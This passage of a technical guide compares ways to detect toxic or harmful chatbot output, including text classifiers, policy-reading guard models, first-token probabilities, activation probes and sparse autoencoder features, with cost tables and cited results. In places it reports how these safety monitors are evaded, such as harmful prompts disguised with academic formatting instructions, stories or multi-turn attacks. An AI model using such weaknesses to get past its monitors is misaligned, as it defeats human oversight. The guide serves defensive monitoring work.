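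Such labels also apply only to the model whose answers were labelled. Given the same prompt, one model may lie and another may answer honestly, so the developer has to run each new model and label its answers again. Two models can also write the same false sentence, one contradicting its own neutral answer and the other making a mistake, and a detector given only that sentence has to score both the same.

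## Choosing what the detector reads

The choice of input depends first on access to the model, then on the number of labels and the computing budget. For example, a detector that reads the model's activations along with a false sentence might distinguish a lie from a mistake, but only a developer who runs the model can supply those activations. The common options are a text classifier, a guard model, the model's own first-token probabilities, a probe on its activations, and features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from those activations.

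### Text classifiers

Logistic regression on word counts needs no language model and takes a few additions per word, but it can't tell an insult from a variable named "idiot". An encoder, a small language model that turns a whole text into vectors instead of continuing it, often can. The developer puts a logistic regression on top of the encoder and trains all the weights together on labelled examples, so "idiot" can count for more after "you are an" than after "the variable named".

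Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an encoder, on about 5,000 ToxicChat requests. Their comparison of training datasets illustrates the typical failure of encoders, which do much worse on text unlike their training data. Text classifiers are very convenient because they work on text from any source, including replies from a model that the developer can reach only through an API.

### Guard models and written policies

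A guard model is a full language model used to judge text. Its prompt usually contains the conversation and a list of forbidden categories, and it outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers can turn this verdict into a score using the model's logits, the numbers it assigns to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If "unsafe" has a logit of 3.0 and "safe" has 1.5, the score is sigmoid(3.0 − 1.5), or 0.82. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that takes its confidence score from the first token's probability, so an administrator can set the confidence required for a verdict to count.

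Many guards are trained on a fixed list of categories. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in this group. A developer whose definition of toxicity matches a guard's list needs labelled data only to test that guard. Building a guard takes far more data. Roblox used over 384,000 examples to train its own, which also accepts custom categories (*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, 2025).

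Other guard models take a written policy as input at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that reason about the developer's policy before they classify a message. The programming forum could write "Flag insults aimed at a participant, but allow variable names and quoted error messages", and change the rule the same day. But the model can't apply an exemption for teasing between friends unless the prompt shows which users are friends.

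Zhang and colleagues tested how well models apply such policies, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. The model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, did so in 54.0 per cent of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3 per cent when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9 per cent when the policy used invented concepts. Exact matching is a harsh measure, because a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in only 54 per cent of cases. A single yes-or-no question about insults is easier, but the drop from 54.0 to 35.3 per cent is a good reason to test any policy that has exceptions.

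Even the order of the rules can affect a guard's accuracy. *LPG* (2026) reports that reordering the policy list changed the accuracy of guards that answer without reasoning by up to 7.4 points. Guards that reason first ran more than ten times slower. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

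### The model's first-token probabilities

Safety training makes a chatbot more likely to refuse harmful requests, even many that it goes on to answer. Hu, Piet and colleagues used this observation to build a detector called MULI in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024).

Researchers took 100 toxic and 100 benign requests from ToxicChat, sampled 100 replies to each from Meta's Llama 2, and counted the refusals. The refusal rate classified about 80 per cent of the requests correctly, but generating 100 replies per request takes too much computation for any service. Many refusals start with one of a few tokens, such as "Sorry", "Cannot" or "I". The logit of a single such token at the start of the reply worked about as well, and it requires no extra replies because the model already computes it when it responds.

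MULI uses the whole vocabulary. For each token i, it takes the probability p_i that the reply starts with that token and computes

x_i = ln p_i − ln(1 − p_i)

It rescales these values to a standard mean and spread and feeds them to a logistic regression. Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus a penalty, λ(|w_1| + |w_2| + …), that pushes most of the tens of thousands of weights to nearly zero.

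Hu and colleagues compared true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent on two collections of requests to chatbots, ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Detector | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| MULI, on Llama 2 | 42.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 6.1% | 63.7% |

These figures are less precise than they look. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent allows at most four mistakes on ToxicChat's 4,721 harmless test requests, so a few hard-to-classify prompts can change the result a lot. MULI also had the advantage of being trained on requests from the same source as the test. When it was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, it still found 33.4 per cent of ToxicChat's toxic requests. When it was trained on ToxicChat and tested on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it found 31.3 per cent of the toxic requests, about half as many as OpenAI's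 API.

MULI needs few labels. Trained on ten requests, only one of them toxic, it had a true positive rate of 13.8 per cent on ToxicChat. The rate rose to 32.0 per cent with 50 requests and 42.5 per cent with all 5,082. But MULI depends on the safety training of the underlying model. With GPT-2, which has none, the rate was 9.4 per cent. With a compressed version of Llama 2, the rate fell from 43.9 to 18.2 per cent.

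The harmless requests with the highest scores included "Tell me something risque", which a cautious chatbot might refuse although it isn't toxic. Like any detector that reads only the request, MULI can't catch an insulting answer to a harmless question.

### Probes and their cost

A probe can score every token of a reply and doesn't rely on the model's tendency to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on blocking requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, estimates how much compute a probe takes to run.

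Each weight in a probe takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a probe that reads a vector of length d from each of a model's L layers needs 2Ld operations per token. With the paper's values for Google's Gemma 3 27B, L = 46 and d = 4,096, this is 376,832 operations. A separate classifier with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. If L and d both doubled, the classifier would still need more than 5,000 times as many.

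The same rule gives rough figures for other detectors. For each token, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters and the larger uses only 5.1 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card.

| Detector | Approximate extra operations |
|---|---|
| MULI | under 100,000 per request |
| Probe on one layer | 8,192 per token |
| Probe on 46 layers | 376,832 per token |
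| Encoder with 125 million parameters | 250 million per token |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 7.2 billion per token |
| Guard with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion per token |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 10.2 billion per token |

Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token. The 4-billion-parameter guard would add about 15 per cent to that computation, and the probe would add less than a thousandth of one per cent. A guard that reads a policy and reasons must also process the policy and reasoning tokens.

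In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a developer gives up for these savings. They trained three kinds of detector to identify prompts seeking information about bioweapons: probes, separate classifiers of several sizes, and copies of the protected model with only the last layers retrained. The training data for all three was about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts included some disguised in ways absent from the training data and some successful attacks by human testers. The team scored each detector on its true positive rate across false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

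| Detector | Added cost, as a share of the protected model's | Performed about as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | less well than a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe taking the peak of a running average | 0.1% | a classifier costing 2% to 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | a classifier costing 2% to 9% |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | a classifier costing 25% |

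The compute figures for the first two probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. The average probably did badly because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage, so how a probe combines tokens matters as much as whether to use one. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear gain. The human testers had attacked other classifiers without knowing about these detectors, so an attacker who targets a probe directly might do better.

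The later Anthropic paper repeated the comparison on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with every threshold set to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, slightly more than against a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The two detectors made different mistakes, so averaging their logits worked better than using either alone. The production system runs them as a cascade.

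### How many labels a probe needs

The Anthropic studies concern weapons, whereas *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) covers harassment and violence, which are closer to toxicity. It tests detection methods on 2,610 expert-labelled passages, using a version of GPT-4o. The simplest method, zero-shot prompting, needs no labels. It asks the model whether a passage contains harassment and scores the passage by subtracting the logit of "No" from that of "Yes". An ordinary probe reads the activations at the passage's last token. Prompted probing adds the question to the passage and trains the probe on the activations at the end of the question, where the model is about to answer.

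Prompted probing needed the fewest labels to do well. With enough labels, ordinary probes also beat zero-shot prompting. Tillman and Mossing plot performance against the number of positive examples but don't name a single point where ordinary probes overtake prompting. If harassment was as common in the training passages as in the test passages, they had about 600 positive examples of it, so any probe that beat zero-shot prompting on harassment needed no more than that. Putting labelled examples in the prompt instead of training a probe on them did not help, and for harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the results worse.

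The zero-shot results are probably too low, since the researchers put little work into the prompt and did not let the model reason before answering. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods. An ordinary text classifier may therefore be enough to detect harassment if the developer has enough labels. Probes had a clearer advantage at detecting wrong answers to factual questions, where every type did substantially better than asking the model.

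Prompted probing takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the reformatted conversation a second time, then a short question for each behaviour. If the question comes after the conversation, the model can reuse its processing of that text for every behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector h as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

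h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_n d_n

Each direction d_i is a feature, and z_i measures how active it is on the current token. Training needs no labels. It adjusts the dictionary until the sum is close to h with almost every z_i at zero. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder has about 512,000 features, 64 of which are active on each token. Researchers find out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size commercial model.

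Labels come in when the developer selects features for a detector. For each feature, the developer computes

gap_i = |average z_i on positive examples − average z_i on negative examples|

Suppose a feature for insults aimed at the reader averages 2.1 on toxic replies and 0.1 on harmless ones, while a feature for programming errors averages 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 2.0 and 0.1, so the developer keeps the first feature and drops the second. A logistic regression on the features with the largest gaps then scores each reply. For a long text, the developer can use each feature's highest value across all tokens (max-pooling).

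With vectors of length 4,096, computing all 512,000 features would take about 4.2 billion operations per token, half as many as the 4-billion-parameter guard uses. Computing only the 1,000 features that Tillman and Mossing selected would take about 8 million. Training requires more computation, since their autoencoder was trained on 136 billion tokens before fine-tuning.

Dictionary learning features are attractive because a developer can read what the detector relies on. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained detectors for bioweapon prompts on these features and on raw activations. One feature that counted towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both detectors scored almost all of them as harmless.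 The detector trained on raw activations had learned the same shortcut, but the researchers couldn't see this from its weights.

Features performed about as well as raw activations overall. They did better on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. Bricken and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test, on 113 yes-or-no tasks with activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They included conditions where features might be expected to help, such as few examples, rare positives and wrong labels. Adding feature-based probes to a set of standard methods and picking the best method on validation data brought no improvement on average. When all the probes read only the last token, feature-based probes won on 2.2 per cent of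 the datasets. Max-pooling the features over all tokens raised that to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, so much of the apparent advantage came from a weak comparison.

The features did not transfer well to new text either. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Similarly, Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooled features beat ordinary probes on harassment and violence, but detectors trained on them in English did poorly in other languages. Bricken and colleagues' better result with translations came from one task and an autoencoder trained mostly on biology text, which may explain the difference.

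Even for finding flaws in the data, the benefit of using features is partly convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed through a feature that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. They then found that an ordinary probe led them to the same conclusion.

### Matching the detector to the project

A developer who can't run the model must choose between a text classifier and a guard. A guard that takes a written policy as input is the natural choice when there are no labels or the rules change every month. A few hundred labelled examples are more useful for testing the guard than for training. With several thousand labels and a stable rule, a fine-tuned encoder takes less compute to run and may well be more accurate.

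Developers with access to the model can use methods that need less compute. MULI suits a developer who wants to screen requests and has a well-aligned model and a few dozen labelled requests. A few hundred labelled replies may be enough to train a probe, and adding a question to the prompt is worthwhile if the service has the compute for a second pass. The more traffic a service handles, the stronger the case for a probe, because its compute stays negligible while a guard's grows with every token.

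The need to explain a detector's verdicts can override all of these considerations. A moderator who has to answer appeals can check a reasoning guard's written rationale against the policy, although the rationale may not describe what produced the verdict. Word counts explain a score exactly but miss context. Sparse autoencoder features are most useful to a developer looking for flaws in the training data. They are hard to justify for detection alone unless an autoencoder already exists for the model.

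## Training a probe on a model's activations

A linear probe on one layer is quick to fit because it has only a few thousand weights. Most of the work is choosing which activations the probe reads and how to combine token scores into one score for the whole text.

### From labelled replies to a fitted probe

Suppose the developer of the programming chatbot has 300 insulting replies and 300 harmless ones, each with the question that led to it.

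1. Run each question and reply through the model in the format that the chatbot uses. The model doesn't have to generate anything, since one pass over the finished text produces a vector for every token at every layer.
2. Choose which tokens the probe may read, here those of the reply.
3. Store the vectors of those tokens at one or more layers.
4. Standardise them. For each coordinate of the vector, subtract its average over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation. Save both numbers, because the probe needs the same rescaling in use.
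5. Fit the weights w and the constant b to the labels.
6. Repeat for several layers and settings, and keep the version that does best on validation examples, which play no part in the fitting.
7. Test that version once on examples from another source.

Storing activations is manageable at this scale. With vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, 600 replies of 200 tokens take about 1 GB per layer. Saving activations can be impractical for larger projects. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved activations in and out of memory took far longer than computing them again, so they recomputed them during training.

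The choice of tokens in step 2 can determine what the probe learns. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 306 true statements. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one. The statement stops five words before its end, so the model could complete it truthfully or not. The probe uses activations only from the unfinished statement, which makes up seven of the 56 tokens in one example. If it also used activations from the instruction, it could tell the two cases apart just by detecting the word "deceptive".

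The statement's vectors still depend on the instruction, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception. Similarly, a detector trained on MASK could learn to detect pressure.

For a second probe, which detects high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio dropped the formatting tokens that mark where messages begin and end. These tokens were identical in both classes and made up 53 per cent of a training example, so they diluted the average.

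Validation examples also need to differ in content from the training examples. If the same question appears in both, the probe can do well by recognising it. Bajwa and Poesio therefore held out whole facts, and relied more on tests from other sources. They trained a probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) on claims about cities, companies and translations, and tested it on arithmetic. In 29 per cent of the honest training examples, the user was right and the model agreed, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting agreement.

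For the programming chatbot, a second source could be replies to questions from a different forum, with labels that follow the same rule.

### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + α‖w‖²

Here p_i is the probe's score for example i, N is the number of examples, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss to train a probe that detects ungrammatical sentences, with α tuned on held-out data.

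The penalty matters because a probe usually has more weights than there are training examples. With 4,096 weights and 600 examples, some w will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the developer assigns the labels at random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe works.

The difference of class means needs no fitting procedure:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

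where μ⁺ is the average activation of the examples with the behaviour and μ⁻ the average of those without it. The score is again w·h + b. Setting b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 gives a score of zero to an activation halfway between the two averages.

The two methods are closely related. When logistic regression starts with all weights at zero, its first step moves w towards the activations of positive examples and away from those of negative examples. If the classes are the same size, this step points exactly along μ⁺ − μ⁻. Later steps adjust the direction to separate the examples better, and a large α limits how far they can move it.

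The adjustment helps when some coordinates are noisier than others. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and insulting replies average 2 higher than other replies on the first and 1 higher on the second. Within each class, the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The difference of means is (2, 1), which gives the noisier coordinate more weight. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's variance gives (0.5, 4). If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the difference of means has an AUC of 0.81 and the adjusted direction has an AUC of 0.94.

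Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give the general form of this correction, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Standardising first would achieve nearly the same gain in the example, but only because the two coordinates vary independently. For a real activation vector of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 600 examples.

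Logistic regression is a sensible default when there are several hundred labels and the text the probe will be used on resembles the training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can separate classes even when their averages are a poor guide to how they differ. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better than the difference of means did. The difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

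The difference of means may hold up better when the style changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains both methods on textbook prose and tests them on medical questions written in several styles. The gap was small except on clinical notes in telegraphic shorthand, where the difference of means had an AUC 0.07 higher on average across four models. The difference of means is also worth trying with very few labels, or with matched pairs of examples, where subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. None of these comparisons used toxicity, so a developer building a toxicity probe should fit both, which takes almost no extra compute once the activations exist.

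A developer with a handful of positive examples should still use all the negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers with between one and ten positive examples. Training on all the negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers), rather than just as many negatives as positives, raised the average AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. They weighted the loss by class so that the negatives didn't dominate training. With 10 positive and 1,750 negative examples, each positive example counts 175 times as much as a negative one.

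The gain nearly vanished with 50 or more positive examples. Adding spam messages written by a language model also helped, about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, so subtle insults may need more examples.

### Where toxicity is encoded

The best evidence on which layer to probe for toxicity comes from Waldis and colleagues, whose aligned probing study compares what OLMo, Llama and Mistral models encode with what they write. The models encoded the toxicity of both the prompt and the reply most strongly in the lower layers. This is a reason to doubt the practice of probing only the top layers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, describes a toxicity probe that was trained on 561,808 Jigsaw comments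 and uses the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens.

The study covers six of Perspective's attributes. Threats depended more on context than sexual content did, probably because sexual content usually contains a telltale word, while a sentence like "I know where you park" is a threat only when read as a whole.

The lower layers may do well partly because they hold a lot of information about individual words, which Perspective's scores depend on heavily. A probe on a lower layer could match those scores by picking up swearwords, and then fail on polite insults. A text-only baseline would help show whether this is happening. A developer who cares about coded or sarcastic insults should compare layers on examples that contain them, and may well find that a higher layer works better.

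Developers working on other behaviours have made very different choices:

| Source | Behaviour | Layers the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | requests for help with cyberattacks | one, halfway up the model |
| Bajwa and Poesio | deception, high stakes, sycophancy | one, with the best AUC in cross-validation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | help with weapons of mass destruction | all, joined into one long vector |

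In cross-validation, the developer splits the training data into several parts, holds out each part in turn, and averages the results. This uses scarce labels better than a single validation set.

Cunningham and colleagues found that probes on all layers consistently let through fewer harmful exchanges than probes on fewer layers, but they had a large training set. A probe on 46 joined layers of 4,096 numbers each has 188,416 weights, and a few hundred labels may not be enough to fit them. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a compromise that combines the tokens within each layer and then the layers, using learned weights at both steps, so the final vector is no longer than a single layer's.

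### From token scores to one score

A probe gives each token a logit, w·h + b, but the developer usually needs one score for the reply. Suppose the four tokens of a short reply have logits of −2, 5, −1 and −2. The common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Logit | Probability | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.50 | misses a short insult in a long reply |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.99 | flags a harmless reply because of one token |
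| Highest two-token mean | 2 | 0.88 | misses a single bad token if the window is too long |
| Last token | −2 | 0.12 | misses an insult that the last vector doesn't reflect |

The neighbouring pairs have means of 1.5, 2 and −1.5, and the third rule takes the highest, 2. Converting each logit to a probability before averaging, rather than after, would give 0.38 instead of 0.50, because the sigmoid flattens the extreme score of 5.

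The first two rules, the mean and the maximum, become less reliable as replies get longer. If the reply had 100 tokens, one with a logit of 5 and the rest at −2, the mean would be −1.93 and the probability 0.13, while the maximum would still be 5. But if one harmless token in 10,000 gets a high score by accident, independently of the others, the maximum wrongly flags about 1 per cent of 100-token replies and 10 per cent of 1,000-token replies.

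An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much that score counts. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. If q·h_t is the same for every token, the result is the mean of the token scores. If q·h_t is much larger for one token than for the others, the result is close to that token's score.

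"Max pooling" can mean taking the highest token score, as in the table, or taking the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens and scoring the resulting vector. That vector can combine values from several tokens, so it may not match any one token's activation. The distinction doesn't matter for mean pooling with a linear probe, because scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the token scores.

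No rule wins everywhere:

- In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a difference-of-means detector had an average AUC of 0.952 across 20 domains when it read the last token. Max pooling gave 0.885 and averaging all tokens 0.853. Averaging only the reply's tokens gave 0.932, so most of the damage came from including the prompt.
- *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), on detecting false answers, found that max pooling beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 2.1 AUC points on average.
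- In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for finding environmental content in text, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

A probe on the last token can do well because that token's vector may already summarise a short text. The false-answer result is consistent with only a few tokens mattering. Toxicity can come from a single slur or, in some sarcastic replies, only from the text as a whole. The developer should choose the rule by testing it on validation replies that are similar in length to the chatbot's and contain insults at different positions.

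An intermediate option is to average the scores over a longer window and take the highest average. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes a probe that does this over 16 tokens to detect unsafe replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Taking the highest average prevents an isolated spike from deciding the result, without letting the rest of a long reply dilute the scores of a harmful passage.

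### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

A developer may want to stop a harmful reply partway through, which requires the probe to score every token. But the labels usually describe whole exchanges, and copying them onto every token mislabels the harmless openings of harmful replies. If replies that begin "Because the list is empty" turn out to be insulting half the time, training with ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5.

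Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first replace each token's logit with the average over the latest M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ_{k=0}^{M−1} (w·h_{t−k} + b)

They call this a sliding-window mean. It keeps a single token with an outlier activation from causing the whole reply to be flagged. They used M = 16, and h here contains the activations from all layers.

They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe judges it to be:

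loss = Σ_t a_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

BCE is the cross-entropy for one position, and y is the label of the whole exchange. Both sums start at M, the first token with a full window behind it. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. When τ is very large, all positions count the same, and when it is close to zero, only the highest-scoring one counts. They set τ to 1.

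If a reply has only two scored positions, an opening with z̄ = −3 and an ending with z̄ = 3, the opening's weight is e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e³), or about 0.0025, and the ending's is about 0.9975.

| Label of the exchange | Loss at the opening | Loss at the ending | Average with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1) | 3.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless (0) | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 | 3.04 |

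In the first row, the probe is right at both positions, since the opening is harmless and the ending isn't. Equal weights would still produce a large loss and push the opening's score up. Softmax weighting gives the opening almost no weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. In the second row, the high score at the ending is a false alarm, and softmax weighting penalizes it about twice as much as equal weights would. The heavier penalty suits a detector that runs during generation, because one false alarm cuts off the rest of a good answer.

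Weighting by confidence in either direction, using |z̄_t| instead of z̄_t, would not work. If the probe confidently scored the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, that opening would get a large weight, and training would push its score towards "harmful".

At the start of training, all the scores are close together, so the weights are nearly equal and training raises the score of every token in a harmful exchange. Openings also occur in harmless exchanges, where training lowers their scores again. Wording that occurs only in harmful exchanges keeps rising in score and receives more and more of the weight.

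When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window: m_t = c·z_t + (1 − c)·m_{t−1}, where z_t is the latest token's logit and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The system then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. With c = 0.5 and a starting value of zero, the logits −2, 5, −1 and −2 give averages of −1, 2, 0.5 and −0.75. The developer can flag the reply as soon as the average passes the threshold. In this example, that happens at the second token if the threshold is between −1 and 2.

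Cunningham and colleagues tested each part of the method on exchanges about weapons of mass destruction. A probe without smoothing or weighting missed more harmful exchanges than the other versions. Adding either one reduced the misses, and adding both reduced them most. The combination also outperformed two losses based on the highest score so far. One of these sends the training signal only through the highest-scoring position, which can make it hard to optimise.

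Results also depended on window size, improving up to about 16 tokens and getting worse with longer windows. Sixteen tokens may be too long for toxicity. If one token in the window has a logit of 5 and the other fifteen have −2, the average is −1.56 and the probability is 0.17, so a one-word insult would go undetected at most thresholds. The best window probably depends on how long the undesired passages usually are. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, run over many tokens.

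The team trained on about a quarter of its dataset because using more brought no improvement. Labels from a larger classifier that had scored each exchange worked about as well as the original yes-or-no labels.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues compared ways of combining tokens on a task where length matters much more. Their probes detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, so the results don't cover the model's replies or toxicity. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on prompts that included very long ones. The harmless long prompts average over 900,000 tokens and are mostly computer code. The team made the long harmful prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or within large amounts of code.

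Besides linear and attention probes, they tried two designs of their own. Both first pass each token's activation through a small neural network. *MultiMax* has several scoring vectors, called heads. It takes each head's highest score over all tokens and adds these scores up. The *rolling attention* probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. They also used AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 further designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones.

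For comparison, they prompted three Gemini models to classify the same requests. The table shows the main results.

| Detector | Overall test error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
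| Rolling attention, MultiMax rule in use | 2.50% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.63% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |

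The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, including several not shown here. A false flag on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false flag on a hard negative.

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99 per cent of the long attacks because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a few attack tokens. For example, if 100 attack tokens in a 900,000-token prompt have a logit of 10 and the rest have −2, the attack raises the mean by only about 0.001. The other linear probe, which was trained in the same way but uses the highest moving average, missed only 1.73 per cent, so the linear weights could evidently recognise the attacks. However, it wrongly flagged 13.55 per cent of the long harmless prompts and 75 per cent of the harmless conversations that resembled attacks.

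Attention dilutes the signal more slowly, but the signal still becomes too weak in long prompts. Even if each of those 100 attack tokens had 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would get only 1.6 per cent of the total weight. Training the attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones cut the share of attacks it missed from 88 to 1.3 per cent, but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe came close to that result after training on short prompts alone, because it averages only within windows of 10 tokens.

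In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe that used rolling attention with the MultiMax rule had an overall error of 2.50 per cent, and the selected probe had 2.64. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21. Both probes beat only Flash-Lite, so the results don't support their claim that the MultiMax probe outperforms all the language models they tested. Elsewhere they call their best probes comparable to Flash and Pro. That is a fairer description given the wide error bars, and still an impressive result for detectors that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

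The selected probe and Flash also had different weaknesses, which the overall figure does not show. The probe missed fewer long attacks than Flash, but it missed more attacks that developed over several messages (26 per cent against 14 per cent) and more attacks rewritten as stories (42 per cent against 21 per cent).

The random starting point, or seed, used in training affected test error less than the probe's design did. The team trained each kind of probe from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with using the median seed, this lowered test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by only 0.3 for the median design. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 3.9 points. Several seeds are still worth running for a probe with a neural network or attention, since one unlucky run can make a good design look bad.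 Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so a developer who fits it to completion needs only one run.

The linear probes in this comparison were probably weaker than they could have been. On a collection of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, while plain logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better fitting would not fix the dilution in very long prompts, but it might narrow the gap on short ones. A developer whose chatbot writes replies of a few hundred tokens should therefore try a well-tuned logistic regression before building a more complex probe.

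## Testing whether the detector reads the behaviour or the wording

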